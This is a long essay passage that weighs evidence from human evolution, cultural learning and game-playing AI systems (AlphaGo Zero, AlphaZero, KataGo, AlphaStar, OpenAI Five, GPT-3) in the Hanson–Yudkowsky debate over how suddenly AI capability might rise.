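Anatomists still disagree about whether the human brain is just a larger ape brain. Herculano-Houzel's group found in 2016 that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, holds about 8% of cortical neurons in humans and in the other primates they examined. Two years later, Chad Donahue and his colleagues found from brain scans that the region takes up a larger share of the cortex in humans than in chimpanzees. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson attributed language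 and cultural evolution to several modest brain improvements, with no clear difference in architecture, but said that evidence of important architectural differences would influence him.

If Herculano-Houzel is right, the change in the brain looks more like extra compute than a new architecture. That fits badly with the idea that a few deep insights separate an ape from a person, but better with another of Yudkowsky's claims, that enlarging a brain had not run into sharply diminishing returns by the time it reached human size (p. 523). But the number of neurons can't be the whole explanation, because long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion in their cortex, more than humans have.

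The comparison with chimpanzees also makes the change look more sudden than it was, because every species in between has died out. *Homo erectus*, with a brain about twice the size of a chimpanzee's, made hand axes and spread from Africa as far as Java. In 2024 Thomas Püschel and his colleagues analysed skulls covering seven million years and found that brains had mostly grown gradually within each species rather than in large leaps from one species to the next, so any jump was in what people did with their brains.

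### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

In a 2007 paper in *Science*, Esther Herrmann and her colleagues compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on the same tests. Some tests were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger, or choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze, understanding a pointing gesture, or copying a solution the experimenter had demonstrated.

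On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans got 59%. On the social tests, the children got about 74% right and the apes only about a third. The apes did especially badly at copying a demonstrated solution. A general improvement in intelligence should have put the children ahead of the chimpanzees on the physical tests too. Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people, and that children use these skills to acquire the rest of their culture's knowledge.

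The result supports Hanson on the kind of ability that changed. It also partly supports Yudkowsky, because an evolved talent for learning from others is part of the brain's architecture. Primatologists including Christophe Boesch and Frans de Waal objected that the comparison was unfair. Humans ran the tests, so the apes had to read the intentions of another species while the children dealt with their own. The children had also spent more than two years surrounded by speech and teaching, so their scores reflected upbringing as well as brains.

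### Knowledge that no one person could invent

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has made the fullest case for culture, notably in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. One of his examples is Robert Burke and William Wills, who led an expedition across Australia and were stranded in 1861 at Cooper Creek, where the local Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate flour made from nardoo, a fern the Yandruwandha also ate, but didn't prepare it the way the Yandruwandha did. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the local method removes much of the enzyme. Burke and Wills grew weaker and died. Their brains were as good as anyone's at Cooper Creek, but they lacked the knowledge that the Yandruwandha had built up over many generations.

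Henrich has also modelled how a society gains or loses skills. In a paper from 2004, everyone in a group of *N* people tries to copy its most skilful member. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few lucky ones are better. The average skill then changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short and β is how much copies vary. If α is seven times β, the group breaks even at about 616 people. A larger group gets better over time and a smaller one slowly forgets. Henrich used this to explain why people in Tasmania seem to have given up bone tools and other technology after rising seas cut them off from the mainland. Krist Vaesen and his colleagues argued in 2016 that the archaeological record doesn't show the link between population and technology that such models predict.

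How accurately people copy can matter just as much. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) cites work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on this point. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, it will pass through about ten people on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it will pass through twenty, and at 99% a hundred. Each additional percentage point of accuracy therefore has a larger effect than the last.

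These calculations weaken the usual association of culture with slow progress. Like the chain reaction in Fermi's pile, a culture's growth may die out just below some threshold and continue just above it. Very gradual improvements in brains could then cause a sudden change in what their owners achieved, even if nearly all of that achievement consisted of accumulated content.

Research from 2024 suggests that this ability is older than Hanson's account might imply. Edwin van Leeuwen and his colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a puzzle box that dispensed peanuts, and in three months none of them worked out how to use it. After the researchers trained one animal in each of two groups, 14 others learned the trick, so chimpanzees can learn from one another something they had failed to discover for themselves. Also that year, Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault compared the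 number of steps needed to make stone tools over the past 3.3 million years. Until about 600,000 years ago, the tools were no more complex than individuals might have managed without a long inherited tradition. After that, their complexity rose quickly. By then human ancestors already had brains well over twice the size of a chimpanzee's. This suggests that larger brains came before accumulated culture, although early traditions may have involved food, wood or skins, which seldom survive.

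### Why the case can't separate the two

A clean experiment would compare ape brains and human brains, each with and without human culture. Kanzi is the closest anyone has come to an ape brain with human culture, and he learned far more than a wild bonobo and far less than a child. Researchers can't deliberately deprive people of culture, but events in Nicaragua came close to such an experiment for language. In the late 1970s, new schools there brought together deaf children who had no shared language, and within a few years the children had created one. Younger children who joined them made its grammar more regular. People in groups can evidently create some kinds of cultural content quickly, but without knowledge accumulated over generations they may still starve, as Burke and Wills did at Cooper Creek.

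These cases suggest that design and content multiply each other's effects. If so, human ability can't be divided into a share from each, just as a field's area can't be divided into a share from its length and a share from its width.

Brains and culture also changed each other. Jan Kulveit (2023), in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, points out that human genes have evolved for about ten thousand generations in conditions that culture helped to create. Children may be so good at learning from others because culture had already made that ability useful. Kulveit compares this to dogs. Chihuahuas are tamer than wolves, but it doesn't follow that their wild ancestors were domesticated because they were unusually tame. Herrmann's toddler results and Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts describe people after this feedback, so they can't show whether it started with brains or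 with culture.

The effects of brains and culture are easier to separate in recent human history. People with roughly modern brains have existed for about 300,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and then arose independently in several parts of the world. Nearly everything from flint blades to nuclear power came from new content, while brains changed very little. For Hanson, this shows how much accumulated content matters. In a 2021 exchange published as Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky took it to show how general the brain's design already was, because brains that evolution had selected for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people could also handle nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy.

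### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, that the human case is weak evidence about AI even if the jump in ability was real. Evolution selected chimpanzees for leaving offspring, not for doing science or building up a culture, and a single animal gains little by passing its knowledge on to others. Small changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology might therefore have been available for a long time without being selected. When selection did start to favour these abilities, they improved quickly. AI developers, by contrast, will be trying to make useful systems the whole time, and will pick up such improvements as they go. Christiano therefore expected AI's usefulness to rise fairly smoothly.

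Ngo was only partly persuaded by Christiano's argument, which depends on apes lacking advanced culture mainly because evolution didn't select for it directly. He gave that explanation a 45% chance. He gave 40% to the explanation that culture isn't much use to an animal until its other abilities are good enough, and 15% to the explanation that culture is too complex for apes to acquire. If the second explanation is right, even a process that had selected for culture all along could produce a sudden gain.

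He also doubted that developers would be so much better than evolution at spotting simple improvements. AI researchers, for example, largely neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* criticised an early version of them. Developers may also be unable to train directly for the abilities they want. GPT-3's developers trained it to predict text and hoped that it would gain broader skills as a result. Christiano similarly described evolution as optimising for one thing and producing another as a by-product.

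In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that the essay argued from ignorance. He agreed that progress in generality should look at least somewhat different if people were aiming for it, but said that showing evolution was different doesn't show that AI progress will be smooth. He argued that evolution adds only a few genes at a time, so if humans gained so many new abilities at once, some small change to an ape-like mind must produce them. He added that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology but less than 10% of the impact.

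The existence of such a change is the strongest part of his case, and Christiano's argument doesn't refute it. The change shows that a small genetic difference can matter enormously, but not that the difference was an insight into thinking, since extra neurons or greater skill at copying would also explain the effect. The figures of 95% and 10% are less helpful, because *Homo erectus* and other extinct relatives had an impact somewhere between the two.

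Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the comparison in 2022 into what he called the *sharp left turn*. He expected some AI eventually to generalise so far beyond its training that it could master physics, bioengineering and psychology. He thought it probably wouldn't need training in its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. The analogy is a good answer to the claim that a system can do only what its makers trained it to do, but the engineers who reached the moon had also studied physics that other people had developed over several centuries.

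### Whether AI already has its version of culture

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, built his objection on that inherited knowledge in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He describes evolution as two learning processes, one inside the other. Each animal learns throughout its life, but what it learned is lost when it dies, and evolution keeps only a slight change in the balance of genes. Culture let people save part of what each generation had learned.

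Pope supports this with a rough calculation. A brain that updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation. If only a ten-thousandth of what people learn gets into the culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as the genes. Brain updates and genetic updates aren't really comparable, so the exact figure means little, but any plausible figure would be large. He concludes that brains were learning quickly all along and that culture kept most of that learning from being lost.

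On Pope's account, AI developers have already made the equivalent change. They put most of their computing power into training a single large model, which learns directly from what people have written, rather than briefly training millions of small models, deleting them and slightly adjusting the design. He doubts that OpenAI used as much computing power to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the final training run. He concludes that future systems have no hidden reserve to unlock that is a billion times larger than what developers use now. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars exploded because it fitted landmines as hubcaps, from which other manufacturers would learn nothing about their own cars.

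Kulveit replied that animals had never lost everything at death, since young animals imitate their parents and beavers inherit dams. Monkeys have neurons that fire both when they perform an action and when they see another animal perform it, which gives them a rich channel for imitation. If passing on more knowledge was such an easy gain, it is strange that so many species with the means to do it didn't. Kulveit thinks that something else may have made the extra knowledge worth passing on. Perhaps human ancestors stumbled on a specific trick, such as a way of combining symbols, that started culture evolving by itself. A small discovery like this could cause a sudden change even if animals had always been able to pass on much more knowledge than they did. He argued that because nobody knows which account is right, nobody can rule out a similar surprise in AI.

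Van Leeuwen's chimpanzee research supports Kulveit's point that apes pass on more than Pope allowed. Pope's point about training still holds, because a model trained on much of the internet is unlike an animal that starts from nothing, but it applies less well to models in use. Kulveit noted in 2023 that if someone explained a new idea to GPT-4 and then opened a new chat, the model had no record of it. Much like an animal's lessons in Pope's account, the content of each conversation was lost unless somebody saved the text and trained a later model on it.

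Pope allowed that AI progress could still speed up sharply in two ways. AIs might contribute more to AI research than people do, or they might gather new data themselves, for example by running biology experiments in rapid succession. He expected both to produce a smaller jump than culture did, and thought that any sudden gain in generality would need a matching expansion in what the system could learn from.

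## 2016 to 2019: AlphaGo Zero and what it was taken to show

In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, retrained its program for the board game Go without using human games. The equivalent experiment for people, rerunning human evolution without culture, is impossible. Hanson and Yudkowsky, who had already clashed over an earlier version of the program in 2016, drew opposite lessons from the result.

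In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player often has more than two hundred legal moves, and a game lasts some two hundred turns, so no computer could examine every possible game. Chess programs of the time dealt with this problem by looking several moves ahead and scoring the position with rules that people had written, such as counting a rook as five pawns. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and reinforcement learning, nobody managed to write good rules of this kind for Go.

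### AlphaGo and the scope of a product

DeepMind trained the networks in AlphaGo, its first strong Go program, to predict the moves of human experts, then improved them through self-play. The 2016 paper *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* reports that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. Many people had thought such a win was at least a decade away. In March 2016 an improved version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

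Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, argued that events had followed his local model. One company, DeepMind, had a big insight and jumped far ahead of everyone else, even though it had published its recipe for the October 2015 version of AlphaGo. It hadn't bought parts from the companies that sold Go programs, and as far as he knew it had used few of the refinements that made the best open-source programs strong. He saw the same pattern in DeepMind's earlier Atari player, a single program that learned dozens of video games from pixels. DeepMind didn't need an expert on each game, because relearning the expertise from scratch was easier than putting it into a form the system could use.

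Hanson replied that a Go program is as narrow in scope as a single product. Small teams often work on a product in secret, and one innovation can transform it. A nation's output combines the work of many teams, so no single innovation changes it much, and a nation that stopped sharing with others would mostly hurt itself. A general AI would have to cover nearly the whole range of mental work in an economy, so he expected its progress to look like a nation's. One large jump in Go was not obviously unusual for a product. He invited his opponents to collect data on software projects and show that some class of AI programs combined broad scope with unusually large jumps in progress.

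This answered the claim that AlphaGo confirmed foom well, but it assumed that general ability is a sum of many separate products. Yudkowsky had offered the Atari player as a counterexample because one design covered dozens of tasks. However, the tasks were all video games, and DeepMind trained a new network for each.

A reader of Hanson's post supplied a small piece of the data he wanted. Arimaa is a board game that its inventor designed to be hard for computers, and in 2015 a program by David Wu beat the best human players. Over the last year of work, the program gained about 400 Elo points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three games in four. A couple of changes gave 80 points each, a few gave 25 to 35, and many small ones made up the rest. This looks more like the pattern Hanson considers usual than like one big insight.

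### How AlphaGo Zero learned

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues published in *Nature* in October 2017, described AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that had never trained on a human game. Its single neural network takes the board as a stack of 17 grids of zeros and ones that show where each player's stones are now, where they were over the previous seven turns, and whose turn it is. The network outputs *p*, a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. It also outputs *v*, a number between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win, where 1 means a certain win for the player to move.

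The network's first impression of a position isn't good enough to beat the best players, so the program explores the position with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Go programmers had developed about a decade earlier. In training it ran 1,600 simulations for each move. A simulation starts from the current position and plays forward, at each step choosing the move with the highest value of

Q + u × P × √T / (1 + N)

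Here *Q* is the average result of the earlier simulations that went through the move, *P* is the network's probability for it, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, *T* is the total number of tries for all the moves, and *u* is a constant. When a simulation reaches a position new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the result in the averages of all the moves that led there.

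Suppose a position has only three sensible moves, A, B and C. The network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and gives the position a *v* of 0.2, which is slightly good for the player to move. After 100 simulations, the search has tried A 60 times with an average result of 0.14, B 36 times with 0.18, and C four times with 0.09. With *u* set to 1, the formula gives 0.22 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.49 for C. The next simulation tries C because it has had so few visits. If C's average stays at 0.09, its total falls below B's after seven more visits, and the search turns to B. If all three averages hold, the 1,600 simulations end up as roughly 400 visits to A, 1,120 to B and 80 to C, so most visits go to B, which the network alone had ranked second.

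The training data consist of three things for every position: the board, the search's verdict and the eventual winner. The verdict, π, is each move's share of the visits, here 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The winner, *z*, is 1 if the player to move went on to win the game and −1 if not. Training then adjusts the weights, θ, to reduce the penalty

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

If the player in the example went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, because the network predicted 0.2 and the result was 1. The second term compares the network's probabilities with the search's, and equals −(0.25 log 0.5 + 0.70 log 0.3 + 0.05 log 0.2), or about 1.10. Language models train on the same kind of penalty, but their target is the next word instead of the search's probabilities. The third term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by *c*, which is 0.0001. It discourages large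 weights, which helps stop the network from memorising particular games.

Suppose training moves the network's probabilities for A, B and C to 0.30, 0.62 and 0.08 and its estimate *v* to 0.4. The first term falls to 0.36 and the second to 0.76, close to its minimum of 0.75. The next search will start out favouring B and can use its simulations to look further ahead. The network learns to make a judgement immediately that used to take 1,600 simulations, and searching with the improved network gives even better judgements. Yudkowsky compared this to capability amplification, Christiano's proposal for training a system to imitate a slower but stronger version of itself.

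A loop like this could drift into error if the program learned only from its own judgments. The rules of Go prevent this because they determine who won each game. DeepMind also tested each new network in 400 games against the best one so far, and used the new one to generate training games only if it won more than 55% of them.

### The results

AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and played 4.9 million games against itself over three days. After 36 hours its rating had passed that of AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol in Seoul, which had taken months to train. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 under the same conditions as the Seoul match. DeepMind then trained a network twice as deep for 40 days, over 29 million games. The deeper network won by 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

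| Version | Trained on human games | Chips used in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | not stated | 3,055 |

GPUs are graphics chips that also suit neural networks, and TPUs are chips Google designed for neural networks. Yudkowsky began his post on AlphaGo Zero by noting that it ran on four TPUs, but that is the hardware it needed to play a match. In training, the search for each move took about 0.4 seconds. If a game lasts 200 moves, 4.9 million games would take about twelve years played one after another, so to finish in three days DeepMind must have run around 1,500 games at once.

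The ratings also show that most of AlphaGo Zero's gain over AlphaGo Lee came from its new network design and learning method rather than from giving up human games. AlphaGo Master used the same design and method, but its training began with human games and it kept some hand-written features. It was already rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games, added another 327 points, so human data turned out to be dispensable.

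Silver and colleagues also measured the effect of architecture directly by training four networks on the same two million games of self-play. Two were convolutional networks like AlphaGo Lee's, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board. The other two were residual networks, which also pass each layer's input forward unchanged, making very deep networks easier to train. Within each pair, one design had separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions, and the other combined them. Residual networks added over 600 Elo points, and combining the two jobs added about 600 more. A 600-point lead means winning about 97% of games. Because the training data was the same, the total gain of about 1,200 points came from architecture, which is strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view of what matters in a single domain. However, the residual design came from image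 recognition, and Microsoft researchers had published it in 2015, so any rival could use it.

DeepMind also trained a network with the same architecture on human games from an online server. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, getting 54% right against 49%, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day of training.

During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what human players know, including several standard corner sequences that it later dropped in favour of new ones. It was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, long forced capturing sequences that beginners meet in their first lessons.

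The program did contain some human knowledge. It had the exact rules, which it used to simulate moves and score finished games. Its designers arranged the input as a 19 by 19 image. They also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning, both to make extra training examples and during the search. They listed these as the parts to replace when teaching the program another game. The search method and the type of network came from decades of earlier research, although neither is specific to Go.

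### The exchange of October 2017

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side of the 2008 debate. Players had built up and passed on knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind's program improved when it discarded all of it. He took this as evidence against the idea that the need to accumulate knowledge holds back rapid gains. He also thought that a single laboratory shouldn't have been able to get so far ahead if progress depended on parts from many companies. He stressed that Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than humans in about two years, without the kind of self-improvement he had written about in 2008. He admitted that AlphaGo wasn't a general AI and that he had lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

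Yudkowsky expected Hanson to defend his view by pointing out that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. He argued that this defence would have to assume that the real world contains a great many facts that are very hard to learn, even for a machine that gets through centuries of Go study in three days. It would also have to assume that people gathered these facts slowly, as culture, and that machines can't absorb them quickly, even though people learn them from one another using only the architecture of their brains. He called this a "new world-wrecking assumption", meaning that the world ends if it is false, and proposed writing it down and watching for evidence against it.

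Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like methods for sorting lists or fitting straight lines to data. Such tools have long been superhuman at particular jobs in many fields. In his experience of software, people solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and the main difficulty is managing the complexity. He thought architecture can matter a lot within one simple tool, but matters much less than the mass of detail in a large system built from many tools. He doubted that AlphaGo Zero was the last tool anyone would need, or even close to it. He said the best evidence on whether broad systems must be complex is how complex existing broad systems are, and that these arguably include the human brain.

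Hanson had a point about how much one case can prove. In the comments he compared AlphaGo Zero to a large terrorist attack, which is some evidence that attacks are getting worse. Each day without an attack is slight evidence that they aren't, so someone who updates only on the attacks will reach the wrong conclusion. Anyone who counts AlphaGo Zero as evidence for Yudkowsky's view should also count the many years in which nobody found a tool like it as evidence against that view.

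But by his own standard, the complexity of the strongest systems, this case somewhat favoured Yudkowsky. One reader pointed out that earlier programs for games like Go were exactly the complicated combinations Hanson described, and that a much simpler system had replaced them. AlphaGo Zero dropped the hand-written features, the second network and the quick random games that AlphaGo had used to help evaluate positions. Another reader leaned towards Hanson but said that a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform would move him strongly towards Yudkowsky, as would a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex, of which AlphaGo Zero might be part.

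Other readers questioned what "general" meant here. One distinguished the trained network, which plays a single game, from the whole system, which learns to play games. Only the system could be called general, and it learns one game at a time. Another compared a general mind to a toolbox. Someone can build a wardrobe with it, even though it has no special wardrobe-building tool, because its tools cover enough of the steps. If general ability works like this, adding tools makes progress towards it and no single tool is decisive.

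A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post compared how efficiently people and AlphaGo Zero learn. He guessed that 120 million people had played Go over the centuries, at about 44,000 games each, or some five trillion in total. AlphaGo Zero had needed about five million, so it seemed a million times as efficient as humanity. Two commenters, ChristianKl and Zvi, replied that the number of games is a poor measure of learning, because serious players learn mostly by solving problems and analysing positions. The estimate also compares one program with a whole civilisation. On the same figures, AlphaGo Zero played over a hundred times as many games as one dedicated player does in a lifetime, so by that measure it learned very slowly but had a great deal of compute.

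### Chess, shogi and games without rules

In the comments, Zvi had expected the method to work on chess, while another commenter, gjm, thought that a chess program would gain less from a large neural network than from searching quickly. Within weeks, in December 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which used one method for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero dropped the tricks that relied on the symmetry of Go and used the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of random exploration. It surpassed Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the rest. It beat the champion shogi program by 90 games to eight, with two draws.

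AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network cannot play shogi. Its four hours of chess training also required 5,000 TPUs to generate the games. Even so, chess programs had been the best example of Hanson's thesis, since people had spent decades adding openings, endgames and special cases to them. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong.

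gjm pointed out that the match wasn't fair on hardware. He estimated very roughly that AlphaZero had 5,000 times as much processing power as Stockfish, and that the same increase for Stockfish would have been enough to explain the result. By this reckoning, the best size for a neural network in chess might still be zero. Stockfish's own developers settled the question in 2020, when they added a small neural network and the program became much stronger.

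In 2019 DeepMind introduced MuZero, which searches using a model of the game that it learns itself. It therefore doesn't need a simulator built from the rules, one of the pieces of human knowledge that AlphaGo Zero had kept. The learned model predicts the rewards, the likely moves and the eventual result but doesn't try to reproduce the board. MuZero equalled or beat earlier systems at Go, chess and shogi, and it also learned Atari games, for which no list of rules was available. It still needed to play an enormous number of real games, though, and the environment still supplied the score.

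### Fifty times cheaper

DeepMind didn't release AlphaGo Zero's code or weights. Six days after the *Nature* paper came out, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, an open-source program that followed the published method, and volunteers trained it on their own computers. Facebook built a replica called ELF OpenGo, using 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks.

David Wu, the author of the Arimaa program and by then an employee of the trading firm Jane Street, reduced the computation needed much further. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu 2019) describes KataGo, which surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. This took about 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for ELF OpenGo. Wu then removed his improvements one at a time in shorter runs to see how much longer training would take without each.

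| What Wu removed | Extra training time needed |
|---|---|
| Mixing quick and thorough searches | 1.37 times |
| Extra exploration, with its traces cleaned out of the training data | 1.25 times |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Predicting the score and who will own each point | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 times |

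Multiplied together, the speedups from the six improvements make training about nine times faster. Wu suspected that the full effect was larger, because several of the methods were still gaining in value when the shorter runs ended, and he attributed some of the remaining difference to engineering. Hanson had asked for data on how lumpy AI progress is, and in this small sample each improvement helps but none accounts for much of the gain by itself.

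Two of the six depend on knowledge of Go, and together they speed up training about 2.6 times. The inputs include information about ladders, which AlphaGo Zero took a long time to learn. Knowledge that DeepMind showed to be unnecessary can still save a lot of compute. Wu concluded that such features are far from obsolete, even though AlphaZero succeeds without them. His savings may not all carry over to other games. The chess study *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) notes that Go gains from finishing more of its long games, whereas chess may gain more from searching individual positions.

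KataGo also bears on Yudkowsky's claim about how far one laboratory can pull ahead. He had suggested that others couldn't copy AlphaGo Zero because they lacked Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise. DeepMind did get well ahead, but it published the method, and within two years one person with a few dozen GPUs had trained KataGo to play at a superhuman level. The lead was temporary, much as Hanson would have predicted for a product. A laboratory that kept its method secret might have kept its lead for longer.

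### StarCraft and Dota

In Go, chess and shogi, both players see the whole board, and a computer can have as long as it needs between moves. In 2019 DeepMind took on StarCraft II and OpenAI took on Dota 2, video games in which players see only part of the map and must act continuously.

One retrospective on the debate says that neither the StarCraft system nor the Dota system could train without human data. The papers on the two systems support this for StarCraft but not for Dota. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, started by imitating about 971,000 recorded human games, which alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning against a league of other versions of itself then raised it above 99.8%, with a penalty throughout for straying too far from human play. Oriol Vinyals and his colleagues found that players trained without the human data were far weaker, and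 described using that data as critical.

They explained that a StarCraft player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and that a good opening brings an advantage only many minutes later. A player that begins at random almost never finds a coherent strategy, so it gets no useful signal about which actions were good. This is less of a problem in Go, because even two random players fill the board and produce a winner.

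OpenAI Five, the Dota system, learned by self-play from random weights and trained on no human games. It practised for the equivalent of about 45,000 years over ten months, and in April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to nil. The researchers supplied human knowledge through a detailed hand-written reward, which gave credit for things such as gold and kills as well as for winning. They also scripted some decisions, including which items to buy, and limited the game to 17 of its more than one hundred heroes. These rewards and restrictions guided OpenAI Five towards sensible play, as human games did for DeepMind's AlphaStar.

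OpenAI Five also bears on whether a system's accumulated training remains useful. During the ten months, the researchers repeatedly changed the network and the game, carrying the learned weights over each time. They then trained a new version from scratch on the final setup. It used about a fifth of the compute and beat the original more than 98% of the time. As Yudkowsky's view would suggest, starting over with a better setup worked better than keeping the weights built up over ten months.

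### A winning strategy that amateurs can use

In 2016, after AlphaGo lost a game to Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky added a caution to his post. He thought machines might remain for some time in what he called the Kasparov Window, superhuman overall but with flaws that a person could find and exploit. He guessed that this window might be wider than he had supposed.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which had by then trained for over 15,000 GPU-days. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although amateurs could beat it. The program let KataGo surround one of its groups with a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned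 the method and won 14 games out of 15 against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer. In 2024 Tom Tseng and other members of the group reported that new versions of the attack still beat KataGo after it had trained against the old ones.

A human player could see by counting that the ring was in trouble. KataGo had learned from millions of games about the positions that arise between strong players, but its own games almost never produced such rings. The content a system generates by playing itself covers the situations that arise in those games. A person with far less experience can work out an unfamiliar case from the rules, which is closer to what people usually mean by generality.

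### What a closed game can show about content

With enough calculation, a program could work out the best move in any Go position from the rules alone. Players' corner sequences, proverbs and textbooks record the results of such calculation, done slowly by many people, so that others needn't repeat it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine with enough compute and a good way to learn can work out this kind of content for itself. Yudkowsky was right to count that against the belief that a machine must take a long time to match centuries of human skill.

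Much of what people know is instead a record of observations. One commenter on his post pointed out that a person who has never visited China can learn facts about it only from what others have said and written. Self-play can't reveal how many people live in Chengdu or which patients react badly to a drug. Some knowledge lies in between. A reader of Hanson's reply suggested that a system like AlphaGo Zero might derive chemistry from the laws governing particles. Another answered that Go is easy to simulate, whereas physicists struggle to simulate even simple atoms. Chemistry may follow from physics in principle, but for many questions it is much easier to do the experiment.

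A perfect simulator isn't always enough either. DeepMind had the complete StarCraft game and large amounts of compute, but its researchers still needed human games to guide AlphaStar's exploration. AlphaStar could in principle have learned everything in those replays from the game itself, so their main benefit was to spare it a search it was unlikely to finish. When good strategies are rare and rewards come late, a lack of content can therefore be a barrier even if a machine could rediscover that content for itself.

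AlphaGo Zero's ability came from its search and from weights shaped by 29 million games, and most of what is in those weights would count as content by Hanson's 2011 definition. In this sense, his claim that capable systems contain a great deal of content still holds. His expectation that this content must come from many contributors over a long time was wrong for Go, because one laboratory produced it in a few weeks. Yudkowsky's world-wrecking assumption was about how fast a machine could take in the observations that people have already written down. AlphaGo Zero couldn't test this because it learned entirely from its own games.

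## 2020 to 2023: text-trained models and the claims of vindication

In May 2020 OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, introduced GPT-3, a neural network trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which had used no human knowledge, GPT-3 learned almost entirely from what people had written. It was therefore relevant to a question that Go had left open, which was how quickly a machine can take in existing written knowledge. Within a few years, Hanson's admirers and Yudkowsky's admirers were both citing language models as proof that their own side had been right.

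### One network, many tasks

Before GPT-3, engineers usually built language systems in two stages. BERT, which Google released in 2018, first learned to fill in missing words in a large body of text. For each job, such as sorting film reviews into good and bad, engineers then trained a separate copy further on thousands of labelled examples of that job.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Tom Brown and his colleagues at OpenAI dropped the second stage and trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token. To get a translation, a user types several English words, each followed by its French equivalent, then one more English word, and the network continues the text. The most likely continuation is the missing French word. The weights don't change while this happens, so whatever the network picks up from the examples lasts only as long as they stay in the *prompt*, the text that the user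 supplies.

Training a network to predict text can plausibly produce this ability because books and web pages contain many glossaries, quizzes and worked sums. A network that picks up the pattern early in a page will make smaller prediction errors on the rest of it.

GPT-3 answered 71% of the questions in a trivia test, more than any earlier system that had trained on such questions and also answered from memory. It got two-digit additions right every time, three-digit additions 80% of the time and five-digit additions 9% of the time. Brown and his colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17, so the network wasn't just repeating sums it had seen. Some of its errors came from failing to carry a one, which looks more like a mistake in calculation than a gap in memorised answers.

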